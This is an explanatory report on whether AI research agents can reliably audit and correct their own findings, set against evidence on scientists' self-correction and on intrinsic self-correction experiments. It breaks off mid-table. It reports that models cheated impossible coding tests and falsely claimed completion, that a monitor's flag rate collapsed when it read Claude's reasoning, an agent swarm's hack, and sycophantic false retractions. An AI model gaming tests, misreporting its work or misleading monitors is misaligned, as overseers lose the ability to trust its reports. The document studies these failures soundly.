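# Can AI research agents be relied on to audit and correct their own claims?

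## What correcting a claim involves, and why it matters when agents do the research

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps of research by itself. It writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and writes them up. The agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text. Other software lets the model run commands, open files and search the web. A person sets a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works towards it for minutes, hours or days. Some agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to test whether they do. Companies can use that research when deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

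Some of what agents report is wrong, and some is overstated. Human researchers have the same problem, and have long dealt with it through review by colleagues, replication by rivals, and published corrections. It is much less settled who does this work when the author is a machine. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) lays out five ways of dividing research between people and AI, from fully manual to fully automated, and lists who does each job. A human handles quality control in every arrangement except the fully automated one, where quality control is listed as "AI (or none)" and accountability as "Unclear".

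### How much research agents now do

Two leading AI developers publish estimates of how much of their AI research their own AI performs. One is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and introduced its measure in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026). Reuters also reported that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the research but had full autonomy in none of it. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

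OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That post, *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that by mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A second OpenAI post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated how often agents finish a task with no human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching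 over training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone.

These are companies' measurements of themselves, made partly by AI. Anthropic's estimate uses ratings by its own models. For its September figures, OpenAI had an agent judge whether other agents' tasks had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The one outside check is by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. As Globaia summarises the result, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times, and attributes roughly 80% of the speedup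 to AI. The gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot see it.

People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge the results, and until recently they also intervened often during the work. In the half-year before the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention gave a person a chance to notice something wrong. As agents do a larger share of the work unaided, people get fewer of these chances, so more of the checking has to be deliberate.

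### The four steps of a correction

Correcting a published claim takes four steps. Someone has to notice the error, accept that it undermines the claim, change the claim where the public reads it, and change the work that relied on it. An invented case shows how some of these steps can happen without the others.

Suppose an agent tests a training method meant to make a chatbot more truthful. The chatbot gives false answers to 60 of 200 questions (30%) before the training and 24 of 200 (12%) afterwards. The agent writes in its paper's abstract that the method cuts false answers by more than half. But the experiment's log shows that after the training the chatbot declined to answer 90 of the questions, and that the scoring script counted every refusal as a truthful answer. The paper leaves this out. The chatbot answered only 110 questions, so 22% of its answers were false. With samples this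 small, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 30% and 22% about one time in eight. The experiment therefore shows little except that the chatbot now refuses many questions. The claim in the abstract is an overstated finding, meaning that it is stronger than the recorded evidence supports.

The error is hard to notice because nothing in the paper looks odd. An agent that checks its draft against the scoring script's output will find that every number matches. To catch the error, someone has to read the chatbot's answers or check how the script handles a refusal.

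Even if the agent does notice the refusals, it may decide that they hardly matter, because a refusal is not a falsehood and a sentence under "Limitations" will cover it. The paper then keeps its headline claim while reporting the fact that undermines it. An agent can also accept an objection that is wrong. If the scoring had been sound and the chatbot had answered everything, a reviewer might still have objected that 200 questions are too few to show anything. That objection would be mistaken, since chance would almost never produce a drop from 60 false answers to 24. An agent that gave way would be making a false retraction, meaning that it withdrew a correct claim. One likely cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the person it is talking to seems to want, at the expense of accuracy. A high rate of withdrawals is therefore not in itself a good sign, because an agent that drops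 every challenged claim will drop the bad ones without showing which ones they were.

The next step is to correct the public claim. The agent might fix the results table but not the abstract, where many readers stop. Or it might write a correct new version that nobody posts. The session in which it wrote the paper may have ended weeks ago, and no agent is monitoring the paper unless a person or a scheduled process starts another session.

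Meanwhile, other people have used the result. A second team has added the method to the training of its next chatbot. Another paper treats 12% as the figure to beat. A safety report cites the method as one reason that lighter monitoring is enough. Correcting the original paper doesn't change any of these later uses. A provenance record, which links a reported claim to the code, data and logs that produced it, lets a reader trace the 12% back to the scoring script. Finding everyone who relied on the figure is possible only if someone has kept a separate record of who used it.

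### Who or what can do the checking

The easiest way to check an agent's work is to have the same session review it, since that session already has the code, the abandoned attempts and the reasons for each choice. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, meaning that the model revises its answer without new information from outside, such as a test result or a document. If the agent treated refusals as truthful when it wrote the script, that assumption is still in the conversation when it reviews the paper.

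A fresh instance is a new session of the same model, without that conversation. It can't rely on knowing what the script was supposed to do, so it has to work out what the script does. Showing it the original agent's explanation can remove this advantage. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic incident report in which an AI monitor reviewed more than 140,000 transcripts of Claude's work. The monitor flagged about 50% of Claude's actions when it saw only the commands and their results, but only about 1% when it also saw Claude's written reasoning, which led the monitor to conclude that the environment was only a simulation. For the chatbot paper, this suggests giving a fresh instance the script and the answers first, and the agent's account of them later or not at all.

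Both of these are self-audits, checks of a claim by the agent that made it or by another instance of the same model. A fresh instance has the same training as the agent that made the claim, and probably many of the same blind spots. A different model should share fewer, though how many fewer is uncertain, so it may question an assumption that every copy of the first model would accept. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give shared training processes, data and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) as reasons to expect AI research outputs to go wrong together.

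A human brings knowledge that is not in the files, such as that nobody wants a chatbot that refuses nearly half of all questions, or that another team tried the method last year and gave up. But humans read slowly, and they rely on the agent too. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a hack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that METR had AI read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and came away with doubts about whether the AI readers were reliable. Even when there is a manageable amount to read, a person's judgement may not be very independent. In a randomised trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts each did a statistical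 analysis with an AI coding agent. The experimenters had randomly chosen which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, but a person who adopts the agent's view that readily does not provide much of an independent check.

An automatic test runs the code or scores the result against a known measure, and an explanation cannot change its outcome. It works best on outcome-gradable tasks, whose results a program can score in this way. If the author believed that the code worked, a failing test shows that it doesn't. But a test covers only what its writer thought of. In the invented case, the scoring script was itself an automatic test, and it contained the error.

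Formal proof checkers are the strictest and narrowest tools for checking claims. They check a mathematical proof written in a formal language and reject any step that does not follow from the ones before, even if the author thought it obvious. They cannot check whether the formal statement matches the paper's English claim, and they are no use for an experiment on a chatbot.

### Inability and unwillingness

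An agent may leave an error uncorrected because it is unable to find the error or because it is unwilling to report it. "Unwilling" here means that the agent can state the problem under the right conditions but otherwise leaves it out of its report. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

AI models seem to be getting better fast at finding at least some kinds of error. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents a benchmark of errors in papers that evaluate public policies, and measures recall, the share of those errors that an AI checker finds. The first "reasoning" models, early in 2025, had a recall of around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five errors in six, and in July a model reached 99%. That last result comes from the part of the benchmark that tests one error at a time. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, which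 the paper measures separately, and the benchmark covers only the kinds of error in its catalogue. Within those limits, the result is good evidence that a current model, told to look for a mistake like the one about refusals, would often find it.

But getting better at spotting errors doesn't help if an agent leaves out the errors it finds. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished the task. Difficulty spotting the problem is unlikely to explain this, since an agent that has just failed at a task usually has the failure in its own log.

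One way to tell inability from unwillingness is to give the same model the same paper and logs in a new session and ask for the worst flaw. If it still cannot find the refusals, the remedy is a stronger model, more time, access to the raw answers, or a test that counts refusals separately. If it names them at once, it already had what it needed to find them. The remedy is then to change whatever discouraged the agent from reporting them: training that rewards finished-looking work, instructions that omit any request to report problems, or an arrangement in which only the author reports on the work. A developer who mistakes unwillingness for inability will switch to a more capable agent, which may just write a more convincing paper with the same flaw.

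### Harm before the correction arrives

In most fields a missed error does limited damage because later work exposes it, though this can take a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light was supposed to travel. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, but the mistake harmed nobody in the meantime.

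A wrong claim about the safety of an AI system is different, because people act on it straight away. If the safety report in the invented case leads a company to relax its monitoring, the chatbot runs under lighter supervision from that day, and a correction six months later does not undo what happened in the meantime. The worry is greatest for hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An error on such a task can go unnoticed and feed into a company's overall judgement that a model is safe.

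Careful outside checking can take months. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, and METR reviewed the part on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15.

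## How often scientists correct their own published work, and what it costs them

Scientists are a natural comparison for AI agents that check their own work. A scientist knows things about her study that readers of the paper can't see, such as which analyses she ran and then dropped, much as an agent has its logs. Her career also benefits if the study holds up. There is decent evidence on what scientists do in that position, most of it from psychology, economics and medicine.

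### The Loss-of-Confidence Project

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney posted a statement about "power poses", the expansive postures that she and her colleagues had studied in a well-known experiment. She disclosed new details of the method and wrote that she no longer believed in the effects. Her statement set off a discussion in a Facebook group for psychologists, which led to an attempt to find out who else would make similar statements. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

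Rohrer and colleagues invited psychologists to submit statements about findings they had published but no longer had confidence in. The study had to be an empirical report of a new finding. The author had to have lost confidence in its main result, mostly because of theoretical or methodological problems in the design or analysis, and had to take responsibility for those problems. Someone who had stopped believing a result because other laboratories kept failing to replicate it did not qualify. Rohrer and colleagues wanted the cases that carried the most stigma. In return, everyone who contributed a statement became a co-author of the resulting publication.

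The project's website got about 4,700 page views, and public comment was overwhelmingly positive. Between December 2017 and July 2018, authors submitted statements about six studies. Seven more came in after the organisers posted an early version of their paper, for a total of 13. Organisers Christopher Chabris and Tal Yarkoni submitted two of the 13. By April 2020 other works had cited the 13 papers 1,559 times, though nearly half of those citations were to one paper.

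Julia Strand's statement concerns a programming error. In 2018 she and her colleagues reported that people listening to speech in a noisy recording spent less effort when a circle on the screen pulsed in time with the voice. They measured effort by how quickly people responded. When Strand later tried to replicate and extend the work, she found that the experiment's program had an unintended timer delay, but only in the trials without the circle. The delay made people seem slower on those trials, so the circle seemed to help. The journal invited a replacement article and linked the original to it. The replacement, published in 2020, reported the opposite result, that the circle increases listening effort. Nobody could have caught the error by comparing the original paper with its data file, because the program had recorded the wrong times.

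Stefan Schmukle now thinks one of his published results was very likely a false positive. He and his colleagues had looked for a link between the ratio of two finger lengths and how masculine or feminine people implicitly consider themselves to be. They had two versions of the psychological test, one with pictures and one with words, and two ways of measuring fingers, with a calliper and from scans, which gave four possible correlations. Among men, only the combination of pictures and scans was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in fifty. Schmukle had reasons for thinking that pictures and scans were the better measures, and he reported only that combination. The simplest correction for running four tests is to multiply the p-value by four, which gives 0.08, above the usual cut-off of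 0.05.

Seven of the 13 statements describe some form of what Schmukle did, which is usually called p-hacking. It means trying several analyses and reporting the ones that worked, without allowing for the number of tries. Rohrer and colleagues stress that this need not involve any intent to mislead, and some of the authors had not understood the statistics at the time. An author's own testimony is most useful for this kind of flaw, because a reader who has only the published paper would usually have no way to tell that three other correlations existed.

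Other flaws were visible to outsiders, who noticed at least two of them first. A colleague who wanted to use Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine's open data for a teaching workshop wrote to them with concerns about their statistical model. Jones and DeBruine looked into it for a couple of days, agreed, and immediately asked the journal to retract the article. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann had reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames such as Kaiser were more often managers. Uri Simonsohn reanalysed an expanded version of their data and overturned the finding, and Silberzahn and Uhlmann then wrote up the correction with him. So even a collection of self-corrections includes some errors that the authors did not notice themselves, though in these cases they accepted the criticism quickly and helped to correct the record.

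### What 316 scientists said about their doubts

To learn whether the 13 were unusual, Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous online survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and another 14% were not sure whether they had. Those who had lost confidence answered questions about the case for which they felt most responsible. Of this group, 56% attributed their loss of confidence to a mistake or lapse of judgement by the research team, and 28% took primary responsibility for the error. The most common primary reason, at 52%, was questionable research practices such as p-hacking and selective reporting.

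Only 17% of these cases were on the public record. Even then, the author had usually disclosed the problem in a later publication, a conference talk or a social media post, none of which a reader of the original article would come across.

Of the 44% of respondents who had lost confidence in a finding, 17% had made it public, which is about 7.5% of the whole sample, or roughly 24 people. About 115 others had lost confidence in a finding but had not said so publicly. About 12% of the 316 respondents, or 38 people, had lost confidence because of mistakes for which they took personal responsibility. These 38 cases appear to meet the open call's criteria, and they are nearly three times as many as the call drew from all of psychology. The comparison is rough because the call was only for psychologists, while the survey was open to every field. Of the survey's respondents, 37% named a psychology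 department and 43% named no department.

Respondents who had kept quiet could give more than one reason:

| Reason for not disclosing | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| Disclosure seemed unnecessary, as the finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Concern about hurting co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable venue | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
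| Worry about how others would perceive it | 24% |

The top reason is partly respectable, because an author who withdraws a paper on a hunch may be retracting a correct result. But an author can also publish the doubt and the reasons for it without withdrawing the paper, which is roughly what Schmukle's statement does. The other reasons concern either willingness or practical obstacles. In all of these cases, the authors already doubted their work, but the public record did not change.

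Rohrer and colleagues recruited through Facebook pages, mailing lists and Twitter, partly in groups devoted to research methods, and they warn that their respondents do not represent scientists in general. The 44% may be too high if people with doubts about their own work were keener to answer, or too low because authors cannot report errors they never noticed. The researchers also make a deliberately cautious extrapolation. If a third of the million or more articles published each year are empirical, and 1% of those eventually lose an author's confidence (a figure they assumed rather than measured), that is more than 3,000 articles a year.

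A poll reported in Times Higher Education's *How likely are academics to confess to errors in research?* asked about intentions instead of past conduct, and 9% of respondents said they would take no action on their own mistake unless someone else pointed it out. Peter Lawrence, a Cambridge zoologist, thought the poll probably understated how many scientists would not own up unless forced to. The survey of actual cases suggests he was right, since most of the authors in it had not gone public.

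### What a retraction does to an author's citations

A quarter of the silent respondents worried about how others would see them. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) measured one form of reputational damage, the citations that an author's earlier papers lose after a journal retracts a later one. They started with 1,423 retractions in the Web of Science, a large database of journal articles. For the main analysis they kept only authors with a single retraction, which left 667 retracted papers and 1,737 authors with 45,039 earlier papers between them, none of which was retracted.

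For each earlier paper, Lu and colleagues looked for two control papers from the same field and year whose citations had followed almost the same path up to the date of the retraction. They used any later gap in citations between the paper and its controls as the estimated penalty. When someone other than the author had reported the error, each earlier paper lost an average of 6.9% of its citations a year, with the loss growing from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors had reported the error themselves, the study found no statistically significant loss.

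There are two reasons to be cautious about treating this as an argument for owning up. First, as Lu and colleagues point out, authors may report mostly innocent or easily explained errors while outsiders expose the worse ones, in which case the milder penalty may be due to the milder error rather than the reporting. Second, *Post retraction citations among manuscripts reporting a radiology-imaging diagnostic method* summarises research showing that well-known scientists suffer more than others after a retraction, except when the cause was an honest mistake. The type of error therefore matters, and authors who report their own errors are not a random sample of authors with errors.

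The other problem is that the study compares authors who confessed with authors whom someone else exposed, but an author can also stay silent and hope nobody notices the error. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of when silence would be the better choice. A retracted paper loses about 2.9 citations a year, and it loses a similar share whoever reported the error. If someone else exposed the error, the author's earlier papers also lose a combined 2.4 citations a year. An author therefore loses about 2.9 citations a year by confessing and about 5.2 if exposed. An author who cared only about citations would do better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure was above about 55%.

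For most errors the chance is surely much lower. In biology and medicine, where retractions are relatively common, journals retracted about 14 papers in every 100,000. Only 21.9% of the retractions in the database were self-reported. Authors care about other things too, and a correction probably harms them less than a retraction. But the calculation helps explain how silence can be common even though scientists who admit their errors seem to suffer little for it.

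Admitting an error also takes time that an author could spend on new work, and employers rarely count a correction as an achievement. In an article for Social Science Space, the organisers of the Loss-of-Confidence Project call this a collective action problem, because everyone gains from a more accurate literature but the burden falls on the author who makes the correction. They also think that fears for reputation may be exaggerated, since people reacted positively to recent high-profile self-corrections in psychology. Research agents have no career to protect, but the rewards used in their training may similarly discourage them from correcting themselves.

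### When an outsider reports the error

Clinical trials are a good place to study how authors and journals respond to correction, because researchers are supposed to state in advance which outcomes they will measure, and there is often a public record to check the paper against. If they then drop some outcomes and add others without explanation, readers cannot tell whether they picked the flattering ones. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked new trials in five leading medical journals against these records and tried to publish a correction letter on every misreported trial soon after it appeared.

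They sent correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials they had checked. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the 67 papers left out 354 planned outcomes and silently added 357 new ones, an average of more than five of each per trial. These corrections should have been easy, because the evidence was a comparison of two documents and all five journals had already endorsed CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. Yet Rohrer and colleagues note that many journals published correction letters only after a significant delay, if at all.

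The statistician David Allison and his colleagues had a similar experience when they wrote to journals about errors in published papers. *How to make published science more rigorous* (2016), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), lists the barriers they described in *Nature*. Editors were often unable or reluctant to act quickly. It was unclear where to send concerns. Some journals hesitated to retract a paper even after acknowledging that an error invalidated it, and some charged a fee to people who were correcting others' mistakes. There was no standard way to request the raw data.

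Journals can also hinder an author who wants to make a correction. An inquiry into papers by the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a former president of Stanford University, cleared him of research misconduct but found that he had "failed to decisively and forthrightly correct mistakes in the scientific record". He had tried to correct papers in *Cell* and *Science*, but according to Scientific American's *When Scientists Don’t Correct Errors, Misinformation and Deadly Consequences Can Follow*, *Cell* initially told him that no correction was necessary, and *Science* initially failed to publish one because of an editorial error.

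Checking published work seems to go better when outsiders have the data and a settled procedure. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 articles from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Teams organised by the Institute for Replication reran the analyses and then tried reasonable alternatives. They reproduced the published results in 85% of cases, but also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Some were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabelled treatment variable. Rerunning the code would only have reproduced such errors, as with the scoring script in the invented chatbot paper. The true rate is probably above a quarter, since many authors had not shared their raw data or the code used to clean it.

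The institute sends each report to the original authors before releasing it, and publishes any response alongside it. About 95% of authors responded, although some sent only a brief note or explained that they could not respond in full. Around two-thirds of the checking teams thought the exchange improved their reports, often because an author clarified a variable or supplied data. Some disagreement remained on only 23% of the articles. These figures are much better than those from medicine, and much of the success of I4R-style checking may come from the expectation that authors will get to answer. But agreeing with a critic does not change the published article, and the authors in this sample had already accepted journals' demands for openness.

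### Whether later research takes notice

Even after a criticism is published, it helps only if later researchers read it. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined the 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published on its own papers between 2010 and 2020. This was a favourable case, because the comments appeared in the same journal as the original papers, and that journal is one of the most prestigious in economics. After a comment appeared, other works cited the original paper an average of 74 times a year and the comment seven times.

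They found no visible decline in citations to the original after the comment was published. To check whether this was due to careless authors far from the main debate, they also examined references in three leading economics journals. Only 41 of the 205 references to the original papers came with a citation of the comment. They also used their own ratings and a survey of the researchers on both sides to check whether minor comments were hiding the effect of serious ones. The pattern held for the comments that raters thought any later paper ought to cite.

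Ankel-Peters and colleagues judged citation trends by inspecting graphs by eye, but they report that Coupé and Reed also found no citation penalty in a formal statistical analysis of 204 economics replications with matched control papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of belief, since a paper can cite a study for its method or data, or to criticise it. Ankel-Peters and colleagues also found that authors and critics often disagreed about whether the original contribution held up, so some of the continued citation may be reasonable. It is harder to justify leaving out the published criticism, as four out of five references in top journals do.

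A retraction has a much larger effect. In Lu and colleagues' data, retracted papers received over 80% fewer citations than their controls after five years or more. Even so, earlier research they review suggests that at least half of the remaining citations still accept the retracted claim.

Sometimes a correction doesn't reach people who cite the original finding. In January 2018 a German weekly newspaper cited Silberzahn and Uhlmann's finding on noble surnames, about four years after the two researchers had helped to overturn it. When someone told the journalist, she published a correction in less than a month.

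### Bounties and audits

Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, thinks science's current way of handling errors does not work. In Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, he gives the example of a 2010 paper by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which influenced financial policy in Europe and encouraged governments to cut spending. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student trying to replicate the results for a class assignment, found an error in a crucial spreadsheet that no institution had assigned anyone to check.

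Elson helped found ERROR, a project that pays investigators to look for errors in influential papers. It is modeled on the "bug bounties" that software companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, more severe errors earn larger payouts. The project plans to check more than 100 papers over four years. In January 2025, ERROR (2025) announced that a reviewer, Will Lowe, had found a major error affecting a core conclusion of a 2018 paper on racial bias and the use of lethal force by police. The project recommended that the authors seek a correction and publicly praised them for opening their work to review.

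Bounties address the shortage of people willing to check papers, but the project has little power beyond that. Authors must agree to take part, as The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* explains, and Pesquisa FAPESP reported early on that authors had declined for two selected papers. An author who suspects a problem has a reason to refuse, so the project's results cannot be used to estimate how common errors are. The project also has no control over journals, and in one case an editor decided that the errors needed no correction.

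*Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes a newer initiative, Audit Clinical Evidence, that looks for errors and misconduct in published medical trials. By its own count, its first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity. By then, 26 clinical guidelines, 94 systematic reviews and 514 articles had cited the trials concerned. Someone now has to go through the guidelines and reviews to find out how much they depend on those trials. A guideline that cites one of them may rest mainly on other trials, so the citation alone does not show that doctors are giving the wrong treatment.

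### Can science correct itself if scientists rarely do?

On a pessimistic reading, scientists know about many more errors than they disclose, journals are slow to act when others disclose them, and later researchers keep citing the original. The usual reply is that science never depended on authors admitting their errors. Rohrer and colleagues distinguish individual self-correction, in which authors point out their own errors, from collective self-correction, in which reviewers, critics and replicators do it. They accept that, in the long run, a community may be able to correct itself collectively without individual self-correction. Stubborn authors may even be useful. If everyone dropped a theory at the first objection, some correct theories would be abandoned too early, whereas a rival who wants to defeat a theory has good reason to keep testing it.

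Recent evidence supports this reply. In the Institute for Replication's sample, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction when the teams changed the analysis, and the median effect was almost the same size as the published one. The figure probably overstates how well published results hold up, because the teams chose papers from unusually open journals and more experienced teams found more problems. But those journals have become more open, publishing data and code with about 90% of papers by 2021–2023, up from 59% in 2014. Checking by other teams depends little on an author's willingness to admit errors, and by late 2025 more than 3,500 researchers had taken part in the institute's one-day checking events.

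Published claims fare worse when they are checked with new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the replications from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Research teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant result in the same pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Some of that fall is expected, because the teams chose only positive results, which tend to include some inflated by chance. Small samples in the replications are an unlikely explanation, since the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

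The share of papers that replicated runs from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which of 13 measures of success one uses, so these figures do not mean that half the papers contained a mistake. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested how those measures behave with samples of the size used in SCORE and concluded that one original study and one replication often do not contain enough information to tell whether the replication succeeded. An author who withdrew a finding after a single failed replication could easily be withdrawing a true one.

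The main weakness of relying on the community alone is that it is expensive and slow. SCORE put 1,500 papers up for replication and completed 164, and it published the results between eight and seventeen years after the original papers came out. Each of those replications may still leave the question open. Schmukle explained in one paragraph that he had run four tests and reported one, which told readers more about his finding than a new study might have. Science may not need individual correction to reach the truth, but correction greatly reduces the time and money it takes.

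So the reply is probably right about the long run, at least in fields where outsiders can get the data and have a reason to challenge the result. It is less reassuring when people will act on a claim next month. It also doesn't automatically apply to research agents. Rival laboratories gain from finding each other's mistakes, but copies of one model may lack that incentive, and they also share blind spots. However, Schmukle's readers had to wait for Schmukle to disclose the discarded analyses, while an agent's can survive in its logs, where an outsider could read them.

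## Experiments in which a model reviews its own answer

An agent can read its own logs, as an outsider can, and having it review its own work takes little effort. Researchers have often tested a simplified version of this review. They ask a model a question with a known answer, tell it to review what it wrote, and then ask for a final answer. The model gets no calculator, search engine or hint about whether it was right, so any improvement has to come from its own review, which is called intrinsic self-correction. Because the answers are known, the researchers can count how many mistakes the review fixes and how many it introduces.

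### Early results

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They tested four models of the time on school mathematics problems, commonsense questions and questions that require combining several facts. After two rounds of review, every model was less accurate on every set of questions. On the mathematics problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The older GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on the commonsense questions after a single round. Those questions were multiple-choice and the wrong options often looked relevant, so a request to review may have led the model to choose a different option.

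Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found three flaws in how those papers measured them. Some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the commonsense questions rose to 89.7% instead of falling sharply. Another paper had put more complete instructions in the review request than in the original question. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the question, the first attempts scored 81.8 and the review lowered the score to 75.1. The third flaw was comparing a debate between copies of a model with a single answer. Debate does score higher, but it also uses many more responses. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on the mathematics problems, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

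In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to write. Self-correction did work when models had reliable external feedback, when they had been trained for it on a large scale, or on a few tasks that suit it.

### When a review raises accuracy

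Whether a review helps depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, b the share of those right answers that the review spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

accuracy after review = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

A model answers a fraction a of questions correctly, and its review then spoils a fraction b of the correct answers and repairs a fraction c of the wrong ones. The review helps only if the share of all answers it repairs, (1 − a)c, is larger than the share it spoils, ab. This means c must exceed b × a/(1 − a).

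Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its review changes 10% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. The review spoils eight answers and corrects six, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though the review is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. To raise accuracy, it would have to correct more than 40% of the wrong answers.

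The more accurate a model is, the smaller the share of right answers its review can spoil before accuracy falls. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the factor a/(1 − a), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. In the second case, a review that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong answer. Reitich also applied the formula to GPT-4's first round of review on the mathematics problems, which reduced the number of right answers from 191 out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong before the review, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. The published totals don't show how many of the nine it repaired, if any.

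More rounds of self-review do not necessarily improve accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same formula to repeated rounds and finds b and c nearly constant across rounds for one small Llama model. If they are constant, accuracy moves towards c/(b + c) wherever it started. In the example that limit is 75%, so accuracy would rise towards it from 60% or fall towards it from 80%.

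For a research agent, a spoiled answer corresponds to retracting a true claim. If that does as much harm as leaving a false claim in place, an agent whose claims are mostly right has to be very selective about what it withdraws. But the two mistakes often aren't equally harmful. If leaving a false safety claim in place does five times as much harm as withdrawing a true one, the review in the example has to repair only 8% of the false claims to be worthwhile, and it repairs 30%.

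### Results for newer models

The results for newer models are better but uneven. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, hard reasoning problems, expert-level exam questions and word games. Review improved the models' average results on every test. The table shows some of the individual results, with b and c calculated from the paper's counts.

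| Model and test | Right at first (a) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers repaired (c) | c needed to break even | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 0.0% | 73.7% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, open-ended reasoning | 35.3% | 6.8% | 21.8% | 3.7% | 47.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 37.9% | 19.6% | 20.4% | 34.5% |
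| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam | 34.2% | 27.3% | 16.0% | 14.2% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 18.3% | 85.1% |

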